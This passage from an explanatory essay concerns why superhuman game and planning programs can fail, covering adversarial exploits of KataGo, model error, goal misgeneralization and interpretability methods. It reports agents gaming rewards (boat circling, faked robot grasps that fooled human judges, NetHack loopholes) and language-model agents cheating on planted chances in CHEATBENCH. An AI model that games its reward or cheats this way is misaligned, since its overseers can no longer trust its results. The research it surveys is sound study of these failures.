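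For a few games, researchers can compare a program's moves with perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites work by Romein and Bal on Awari, a board game for which they had a complete database of correct moves. The two top programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although experts had thought they were almost perfect. No opponent of the time was good enough to exploit these errors. Go and chess have no complete database, so researchers have to find errors in other ways, such as by attacking a program or looking for contradictions between its answers.

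### Equal strength, unequal resistance

A winning record would at least be an indirect sign of reliability if stronger programs were always harder to exploit. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) tested whether they are, using Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, uses no search. Rubin built a rival that imitates other programs and then searches by guessing the opponent's hidden cards many times and averaging the results. One version of the rival won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were about equally strong.

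Rubin then froze each program and trained an attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The attacker won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the rival with 16 guesses per decision, even though the two programs had looked equal head to head.

Rubin points out a flaw in the comparison, which is that the rival wasn't quite the same player in both tests. In the head-to-head games it made 64 guesses and didn't know which cards were in the opponent's deck, while in the attack it made 16 and did know. When the rival made 64 guesses and knew the deck, the attacker won 69.3% of games, so the gap was still 21 points. More guesses did not make the rival harder to exploit here. Any trained attacker gives only a lower limit on how exploitable a program is, so a better one might close the gap, especially if search makes a program harder to learn against without making it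 sounder.

Rubin's results also show that a head-to-head record can take many games to produce and still reveal little. In a separate test under competition timing, he needed 10,000 games to show that a version of the rival was stronger than ByteRL, with a win rate of 51.35%. The difference in resistance was far larger, and no number of games between the two programs would have uncovered it.

### When rarity is a good answer

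One can reply that all of this concerns very rare positions. Large rings hardly ever arise in Go unless someone plays for them, and years of ordinary use had not exposed the problem. It matters little to a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. The developer evidently also values ordinary strength, since only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games start from the special positions.

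Whether a rare weakness matters depends on who or what chooses the situations a policy faces and on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a policy gains 1 unit per use, but has a weakness that comes up once in 100,000 uses and always leads to failure. If each failure means a loss of 1,000 units, the average loss from the weakness is 0.01 units per use, and the policy is still well worth using. If each failure means a loss of a million units, the average loss is 10 units per use, and the policy isn't worth using. A test would probably miss the weakness, because it takes about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

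If a failure causes a loss of only 1,000 units, but an opponent learns to trigger the weakness in half of all uses, the average loss per use rises from 0.01 units to 500. The old failure rate no longer applies because the opponent has changed which situations the system faces. This is roughly what happened to KataGo, and after the attack became known, other online players began to find new kinds of ring of stones that worked.

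Opponents differ in how much they can learn, though. The attackers of KataGo could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed. A company's competitor may see only a few of the company's decisions a year and have no copy to practise on. The company can also withdraw a policy after the first suspicious loss, provided that loss does not ruin it. These obstacles make an attack harder, but Pelrine beat programs he had no special access to, which is a reason not to rely on the obstacles entirely.

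The reply is strongest where nobody gains from the failure and so nobody looks for weaknesses, as with a policy that controls the heating of a building. Even there, a winter unlike any in the training data could make the policy fail.

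## How strategies fail when the world differs from the training environment

The rules of Go are the same in a match as in training, so it took an opponent to make KataGo fail. Outside games, an agent usually trains in a model, either a programmed simulator or a neural network that has learned from past data to predict what happens next. The agent then has to act in the real world, where it can fail even without an opponent. The model may be wrong about how the world behaves. The reward may not match what the developers wanted. Or the agent may have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training.

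### Small errors over a long horizon

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in reality. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

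$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here V is the value in the real world and V̂ is the value in the model. The reward error ε_R is the model's largest error in the expected reward of any state. The transition error ε_T is the largest sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each possible next state.

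Take a discount factor γ of 0.99, a transition error of 0.001 and no reward error. Probability wrongly given to one outcome is missing from another, so each misplaced bit counts twice, and the model misplaces at most 0.0005 of the probability per step. In other words, it goes wrong about once in 2,000 steps. The limit is then

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.001}{2\times 0.01^2}=4.95$$

The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an error of one in 2,000 per step can become almost 5% of the total.

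Lobel and Parr also derive a tighter limit, which for these numbers is 4.72, and give an example that reaches it. Their example amounts to a machine that earns 1 unit per step and never breaks in the simulator. The real machine has a 1-in-2,000 chance of breaking permanently at every step. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 95.28 in reality.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count, and Luo and colleagues note that the error in value can grow with its square. The same transition error can change the value by less than half a percent of its maximum when γ is 0.9, but the limit rises to a third of the maximum when γ is 0.999. For this reason, some methods that learn their own model simulate fewer than 10 steps at a time. Such short simulations are awkward for strategy, because they end before a benefit that arrives a hundred steps later, and the agent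 has to rely on an estimate of it.

These figures compare how one policy performs in the model and in reality. A developer who chooses the best policy in the model also wants to know how much worse it performs in reality than the truly best policy. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the limit, or about 9.4 here, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the chosen one, each by up to the limit.

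These are all worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. The lemma is also hard to apply because ε_T is the largest error in any state, which can rarely be measured for a real system. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that instead averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model. Luo and colleagues give another version, which averages the error over data that an earlier policy collected and adds a penalty for how much the new policy differs from the earlier one.

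Even a small change in policy can make the penalty large enough to void the guarantee. If the earlier policy chose evenly between two actions and γ is 0.99, a new policy that takes one of them slightly more than 50.25% of the time has a penalty above 100, the largest value any policy can have. The formula is very loose, so a policy may differ far more than this and still do well. But the data usually come from existing practice, so there is no useful guarantee for a policy that departs from it, as a non-intuitive strategy does.

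*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar limit for models without randomness, but the proof assumes that small differences between the real and simulated states hardly grow. When γ is 0.99, they must grow by less than about 1% per step, including the effect of the policy's own reactions. That seems unlikely in many contests, where a small early difference can decide the result.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

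Training selects the policy that scores highest in the model, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. If 1,000 strategies are all really worth 50, and the model's errors about them are independent with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will on average be about 56.5, but the chosen strategy will still be worth 50. With only 10 strategies, the highest estimate would be about 53. Searching more strategies therefore widens the gap between the chosen strategy's estimated and actual value. It can also cause real improvements to be missed, since one of the overestimated strategies would usually score higher than a strategy truly worth 53.

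A reinforcement learner trained in a learned model of its environment can learn to seek out states where the model is wrong, because its actions determine which states it reaches. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens in the video game *Doom*, then trained an agent entirely inside this network. The agent had to avoid fireballs shot by monsters. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting any in some runs, and if a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies fail in the real game, usually because they visit states unlike those the network learned from. They had also given the agent access to the network's internal state, which made these tricks easier to find.

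### When the score is not the purpose

A perfect simulator would not help if the reward were wrong. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players get points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

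Developers often have to reward a stand-in for the real goal. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly reward the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create a set of StarCraft II battles for testing teams of agents, told Dharna and colleagues about a similar case. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, but one race's shields regenerate, so the agents learned to let the enemies recover and then damage them again. If a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns 1, killing it immediately earns 150. Depleting its shield and letting it recover fully four times before killing it earns 350.

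In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the developers have left a rule unstated. Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable blocks, ramps and walls. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever, so the researchers enclosed the play area. The hiders later learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them out through the wall. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground. These strategies won under the simulator's rules but would fail with real boxes, so they are also examples of a wrong model.

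Current AI agents built on language models also take such shortcuts. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories, made it clear that they expected honest work, and planted opportunities to cheat. For example, an agent told to win a game of chess or Go could find a clue to a strong program and consult it. The share of these games in which an agent tried to use the program ranged from 0% to 100%. Averaged over all ten categories, the agents' cheating scores ranged from 11% to 78%. Adding an instruction to work independently or not to cheat could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Because the opportunities were planted, these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't show that an agent is honest, because the agent may take other kinds of opportunities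 to cheat.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also fail when the reward is right, if something other than the intended goal predicts the reward equally well in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard example, an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

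For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and "go right" was probably easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues then tried to find out what the agent was aiming for. Its network's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference, which suggests that the estimate reflected reaching the wall. But when they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, even though the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate had learned different wrong goals, so someone who looked only at the value estimate would have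 predicted the agent's behaviour incorrectly.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. The same could happen in a strategic problem where a resource is scarce throughout training and plentiful afterwards.

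A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level went to coins wherever they were. Such small changes are not always enough. In another experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in or near one corner. Langosco and colleagues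 had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one call for different behaviour. The agent learned the intended goal only once these levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the third.

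Their theory shows why a small share of telling levels may not be enough. Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average. If 1% of levels are telling, a policy that fails completely in all of them loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may well stop at that policy. The same policy will fail nearly always if nearly all the situations it meets in use are telling.

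### A loophole can look like a discovery

Most of these failures came to light because someone watched the agent and knew what it was supposed to be doing. Even a non-expert could see that a burning boat going in circles was not winning a race, but someone who saw only the score would have thought the agent was an exceptionally good racer.

Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about such a misunderstanding in the StarCraft battles, this time in experiments without the extra reward for damage. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently for them. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight.

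Another agent reached a record 40% success rate at finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in *NetHack* whom earlier methods had often failed to reach. The researchers found that it stayed on the first level, hunting and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared to change shape at random, and when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. A reward that has worked for weaker agents may therefore stop working for a stronger one.

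Learned strategies can also fool human judges. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

When a strategy is non-intuitive, observers have no clear picture of good play to compare it with. The program's results no longer help them tell a discovery from a mistake, because those results come from the same simulator and reward that may be at fault. For example, a policy for supplying a chain of shops might keep one warehouse almost empty and earn a record profit in the simulator. The warehouse may be unnecessary, but the simulator may also leave out the days when lorries arrive late, or the reward may not account for customers who give up and never return.

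A wrong goal is even harder to notice, because the agent behaves well in every situation that resembles training. Before testing CoinRun agents with the coin in a new place, somebody had to suspect that the agents might be heading to the right instead of to the coin. If experts can't tell the purpose of each stage of a strategy, they also don't know which change of circumstances would reveal a wrong goal.

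Continuing to measure an agent's reward once it is in use can reveal some of these failures. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on when the situation changes, whereas an agent that exploits a misstated reward scores well. Monitoring the reward would therefore eventually expose the CoinRun agent, but the boat would appear to be succeeding.

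### What more varied training can fix

Varied training helps most against wrong goals, as long as the variation distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong ones. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Developers who don't know which wrong goal to expect can't simply add the right levels by hand.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that automatically look for useful training levels. These methods estimate the agent's regret on each level (the difference between the best possible result and the agent's own) and train it more often on levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often even if they were rare at first. In theory, if a policy's worst-case regret is within some small amount of the lowest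 possible, the policy loses no more than that amount under any mixture of the available levels.

In practice, the methods generally did better than random variation but did not always succeed. The most advanced one learned the right goal in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from a wrong one. To do this, it needed the exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with an ordinary algorithm. No such algorithm exists for a hard strategic problem. When the method had to estimate the best possible result from what agents had achieved so far, it did worse than random variation in the task with keys and chests.

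An agent can also learn to distort the regret estimate. In an earlier method called PAIRED, this estimate is the difference between two agents' scores, and a third agent is rewarded for designing levels that increase it. Dharna and colleagues report that when PAIRED's developers tried the method with a simulated robot, the third agent seemed to recognise which of the two it was designing for, and made the task harder for one and easier for the other. The developers never fully worked out how it did this.

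In a contest, training has to vary the opponents too. Samvelyan's MAESTRO method keeps a collection of past opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learner did badly against it. In his laser-tag and car-racing games, pairing the environment that was hardest on average with the opponent that was hardest on average did not always produce the highest regret. Varying the two separately can therefore miss the combinations in which the learner is weakest.

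Varying the simulator during training only partly makes up for a wrong model. If developers don't know how slippery a floor is, they can train the agent on many degrees of slipperiness so that it is less likely to depend on any one of them. But they can only vary what the simulator contains. If lorries are never late in any version of the warehouse simulator, the agent won't learn to keep a reserve. Similarly, the box-riding seekers could have used their trick on any map with the same faulty physics.

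A misstated reward is the hardest problem to correct by varying the training environments. An agent trained on many race courses would still have a reason to circle wherever circling earned more than finishing. Different courses might have kept the boat from depending on one lagoon, and Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have learned to circle forever if the course had been laid out slightly differently. The regret-based methods have the same limitation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels that matter, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there. If it is, training on those levels would teach the agent the developers' mistake more thoroughly.

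## What can be read from inside the network

The CoinRun agent's value estimate was a poor guide to its behaviour, but it is only one of the network's outputs. To produce its outputs, a network computes intermediate numbers called activations, which change with each input while the weights stay the same. AlphaZero's chess network has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 main layers. Anyone with a copy of a network can record its activations, but working out what they mean is hard. If researchers could read a plan or a goal from them, they would not have to guess which test might reveal a bad one.

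### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about a position from the network's activations, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. A conventional program computes the right answer for many positions, and training finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes close to that answer. Researchers then test the probe on positions it has not seen. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself, even if the network had not.

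In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed another 116. They measured accuracy with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in AlphaZero's training but above 0.75 in the middle layers after 64,000 of the million training steps. The researchers could also predict from the activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so its network had learned something close to several human concepts through self-play alone.

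An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 where the probe rated White much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The players were most likely halfway through exchanging queens. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its scoring rules don't have to account for them, but AlphaZero's network does. At least some of the errors therefore reflect a real difference between the programs.

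A probe can show that information is present in the activations but not that the network uses it. For example, McGrath and colleagues could read the number of pieces each player has from every layer, at every stage of training, and even from the raw input, so they could also have read it from a network that did not use it. To check for this, they trained other probes on the raw input and found that many harder concepts were easier to read from the activations. But a probe may also have detected something that tends to occur with the concept rather than the concept itself.

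One could try to settle this by changing the concept on the board and watching the network's response, but often one can't change only that concept. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king, so a change in the network's output could be due to the queen's safety or the king's exposure.

Probes also detect only the concepts that someone has thought to look for, and the concept behind a non-intuitive move may not have a name yet.

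### Changing the activations

Researchers can avoid the problem of the queen by leaving the board alone and changing the network's activations directly. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with the open-source chess program Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off Leela's search and studied the network alone, which is still rated above 2600 on the website Lichess. They wanted to know whether it looks ahead to future moves internally or relies entirely on patterns in the current position.

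In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a slightly altered version of each puzzle, chosen so that Leela's preferred move changed a lot while a weaker network's output hardly did. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered version. If the winning move became much less likely, those activations carried information the network needed.

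The square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The first move's square and the altered square naturally matter too. Among the other 61 squares, replacing the activations of even the most sensitive one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

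Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could predict the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

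This is strong evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but it comes from puzzles selected to make looking ahead likely. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not, which left 22,500. Sacrifices were overrepresented in this set. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

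Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead fails in them or something else overrides it. It concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. If so, someone who knew that Leela could look ahead, and even which components did it, could still wrongly predict that it would find a winning move.

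### Plans in Sokoban

The most complete accounts of planning come from Sokoban, a much simpler game in which a single player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error and had no separate search or model of the rules. For each square, the paper's probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so.

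These probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each and did far better than probes given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The agent seemed to extend its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues then wrote different plans into the activations and could steer the agent into carrying them out, so the plans in the activations affect what the agent does.

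That last step is important. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used several probes to change a Sokoban network's activations and counted how often the network's action changed to match. The probe for box directions had a strong effect and the one for the agent's own direction had a mild effect, but most of the others had little effect. Without this test, researchers might have mistaken any of those others for part of the plan.

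*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to particular channels, each of which holds one number per square. Some channels store plans for later, which lets the network track two boxes that will cross the same squares at different times. The researchers labelled the channels by function, then tested the labels on 10,000 moves by changing the channels to try to make the agent take a different action. The success rate was high for every group of channels except those for the agent's own movement.

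Sokoban makes this kind of work easier because it has no opponent or hidden information, and a person can check a plan by following the arrows. In Go or Stratego, a plan has to include different responses to different moves by the opponent, so nobody could draw it as one set of arrows.

KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones would be a good subject for the same methods. If its developer is right that the cause is a local method of judging groups, a probe might read the number of empty points next to an ordinary group correctly but give too high a number for a ring. Correcting that number in the activations should then lower KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning. The explanation needs such a test because the vision transformer has the same weakness.

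### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a single input that most affected the network's choice. One way to make one is to blur or hide each part in turn and measure how much the output changes. People still have to decide what the map means.

Suppose a map of a chess position highlights an enemy knight. One expert says the network is avoiding an attack by the knight, and another says the knight matters only because it blocks a rook. The map fits both explanations. To test them, one could replace the knight with a pawn, which still blocks the rook but can't make the same attack. A change in the network's choice would support the first explanation, and no change would support the second.

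Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this kind of test to three types of saliency map for agents that play Atari games. They also reviewed other researchers' use of such maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses. A map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. McGrath and colleagues cite a study in which explanations from trained and untrained networks looked the same.

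Saliency maps are particularly limited for strategy because each one covers a single decision. A map for move 37 could have highlighted the white stone next to it, but it could not have shown why the black stone would be useful a hundred moves later.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

One can also train a simpler model, called a surrogate policy, to imitate the network. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the agent's speed is above 3. Each result leads to another test or to an action.

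VIPER, a well-known method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), builds the tree in rounds. In the first round, the network plays, and VIPER trains a tree on the situations that arise and the network's choice in each. In each later round, the latest tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains the next tree on the whole collection. Having the tree play is useful because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn what to do there. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

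VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a bad choice does more damage. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, the weight of a situation s is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the value of situation s if the network plays as usual, and Q(s,a) is the value if it first takes action a and then plays as usual. The weight is therefore the difference in value between playing as usual and first taking the worst possible action.

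People usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are ordinary good moves and 10 are moves no expert would have proposed. A tree that copies only the ordinary moves has a fidelity of 99%. But if the program beats the best humans because of the other 10, the tree doesn't explain why it wins.

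VIPER's weights don't solve this. Suppose that in one position the obvious move is worth 0.6 and every other move 0.1, while in another a strange move is worth 0.6, the expert's choice 0.5 and the worst move 0.1. VIPER gives both positions a weight of 0.5. But a tree that picks a wrong move in the first position loses 0.5, while one that plays the expert's move in the second loses only 0.1. A small tree with room for only one of the two best moves does better to get the first position right and play the expert's move in the second.

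A larger tree could copy more of the strange moves, but it would be harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. A tree that checks at most five conditions can't reproduce a decision that depends on 200 small factors. Some networks may be a poor match for trees of any size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted from them perform poorly. An organisation could replace the network with the tree, which would make the explanation accurate by definition, but it might lose the superhuman play.

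### Finding concepts that human games lack

Probes need a human concept to start from, and trees tend to lose moves that humans would not have found. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were only 75 rating points apart, so whatever separated them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position, its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation, such that

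$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step t. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The product is a weighted sum, as in a probe, but no person has supplied the answers. If one activation is high throughout the preferred line and low throughout the rejected lines, a vector that picks out that activation alone will do. Among the vectors that fit, the method chooses one with small weights, most of them 0. It also reverses the inequality to find things that AlphaZero is trying to avoid.

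Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they tested whether another program could learn the concept each vector represented. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. The early version learned much more from concepts that passed than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

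The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reproduce it more accurately than the human ones, however many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. A concept that is "novel" in this sense fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but players may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine known ones in unusual ways.

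In one example, a grandmaster chose to develop his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated it to e3 when a black pawn advanced to attack it. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

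### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but were not told what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

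| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and they described some of the ideas as new or "not natural". Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Changes in whole puzzles with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less than three times its standard error rather than about seven. If the 3 unchanged scores are left out, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

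The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, although the early version of AlphaZero had been compared with copies trained on random positions. The participants may have learned the particular concepts or just got used to looking for the kind of move AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues consider the second possibility less likely for players of this level, who routinely look for surprising ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

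The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is usually a good guide in chess, but players could also raise their scores by copying its mistakes. The experiment also had no control group, so it can't refute Andrulis and colleagues' fifth premise, that current methods of explanation don't reach the level of strategy.

Still, this is the only study here in which people learned something previously unnamed from inside a superhuman program and then seemed to predict the program better. It suggests that the very best experts can learn some non-intuitive strategies. It is unknown whether less exceptional specialists could learn them in the same way.

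### How much of a strong program's strategy this explains

Researchers have explained only a small part of any strong game program's strategy. Leela's network has 360 attention heads, which move information between squares. Jenner and colleagues matched 78 of them to the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Even those 78 probably do other things too, and the researchers say they don't know exactly which algorithm the network uses to look ahead.

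Most of this work also leaves out the search, without which AlphaGo Zero, for example, was a much weaker player. McGrath and colleagues and Jenner and colleagues studied only the networks. Schut and colleagues did use the search, but they taught only 13 concepts, and their selection favoured ones that could be taught.

Failing to find a concept in a network is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues could read threats fairly well from AlphaZero's early layers but much less well from later ones. The later layers may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Someone who searched a network for a dangerous goal and found none would face the same uncertainty.

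## Explaining a strategy to the person who must act on it

Probes and altered activations are tools for researchers. A manager deciding whether to follow a program's advice would rather know what is likely to happen next and how competitors will respond. Andrulis and colleagues took their four requirements for domain-level explanations from scenario planning, in which planners write out several possible futures and ask how a plan would do in each. An explanation should project future events, including competitors' behaviour, and answer what-if questions. It should also show the risks that come from chance and from other people's decisions, and warn the user when the model probably doesn't fit the situation. Scenario planning is mostly qualitative, and they hope a learned policy can add numbers.

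### Why cut fares where there is no competition?

Suppose a ferry company runs a northern and a southern route, and a rival has just started competing on the northern route. The manager would cut fares there, but a learned policy recommends cutting them on the southern route, where the company has no competitor.

The manager asks why the policy selects a fare cut in the south over one in the north. A contrastive explanation answers this by covering only what differs between the two choices. To produce it, the program simulates each choice many times, with the policy making all the company's later decisions and a model of the rival reacting, and compares the outcomes. Suppose the rival also enters the southern route in 70% of the runs after a cut in the north, but in only 20% after a cut in the south, because low fares make the route less attractive.

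| Profit over two years, in millions | Cut in the south | Cut in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Northern route | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Southern route, if the rival stays out | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Southern route, if the rival enters | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Chance that the rival enters | 20% | 70% |
| Average total | 8.4 | 7.9 |

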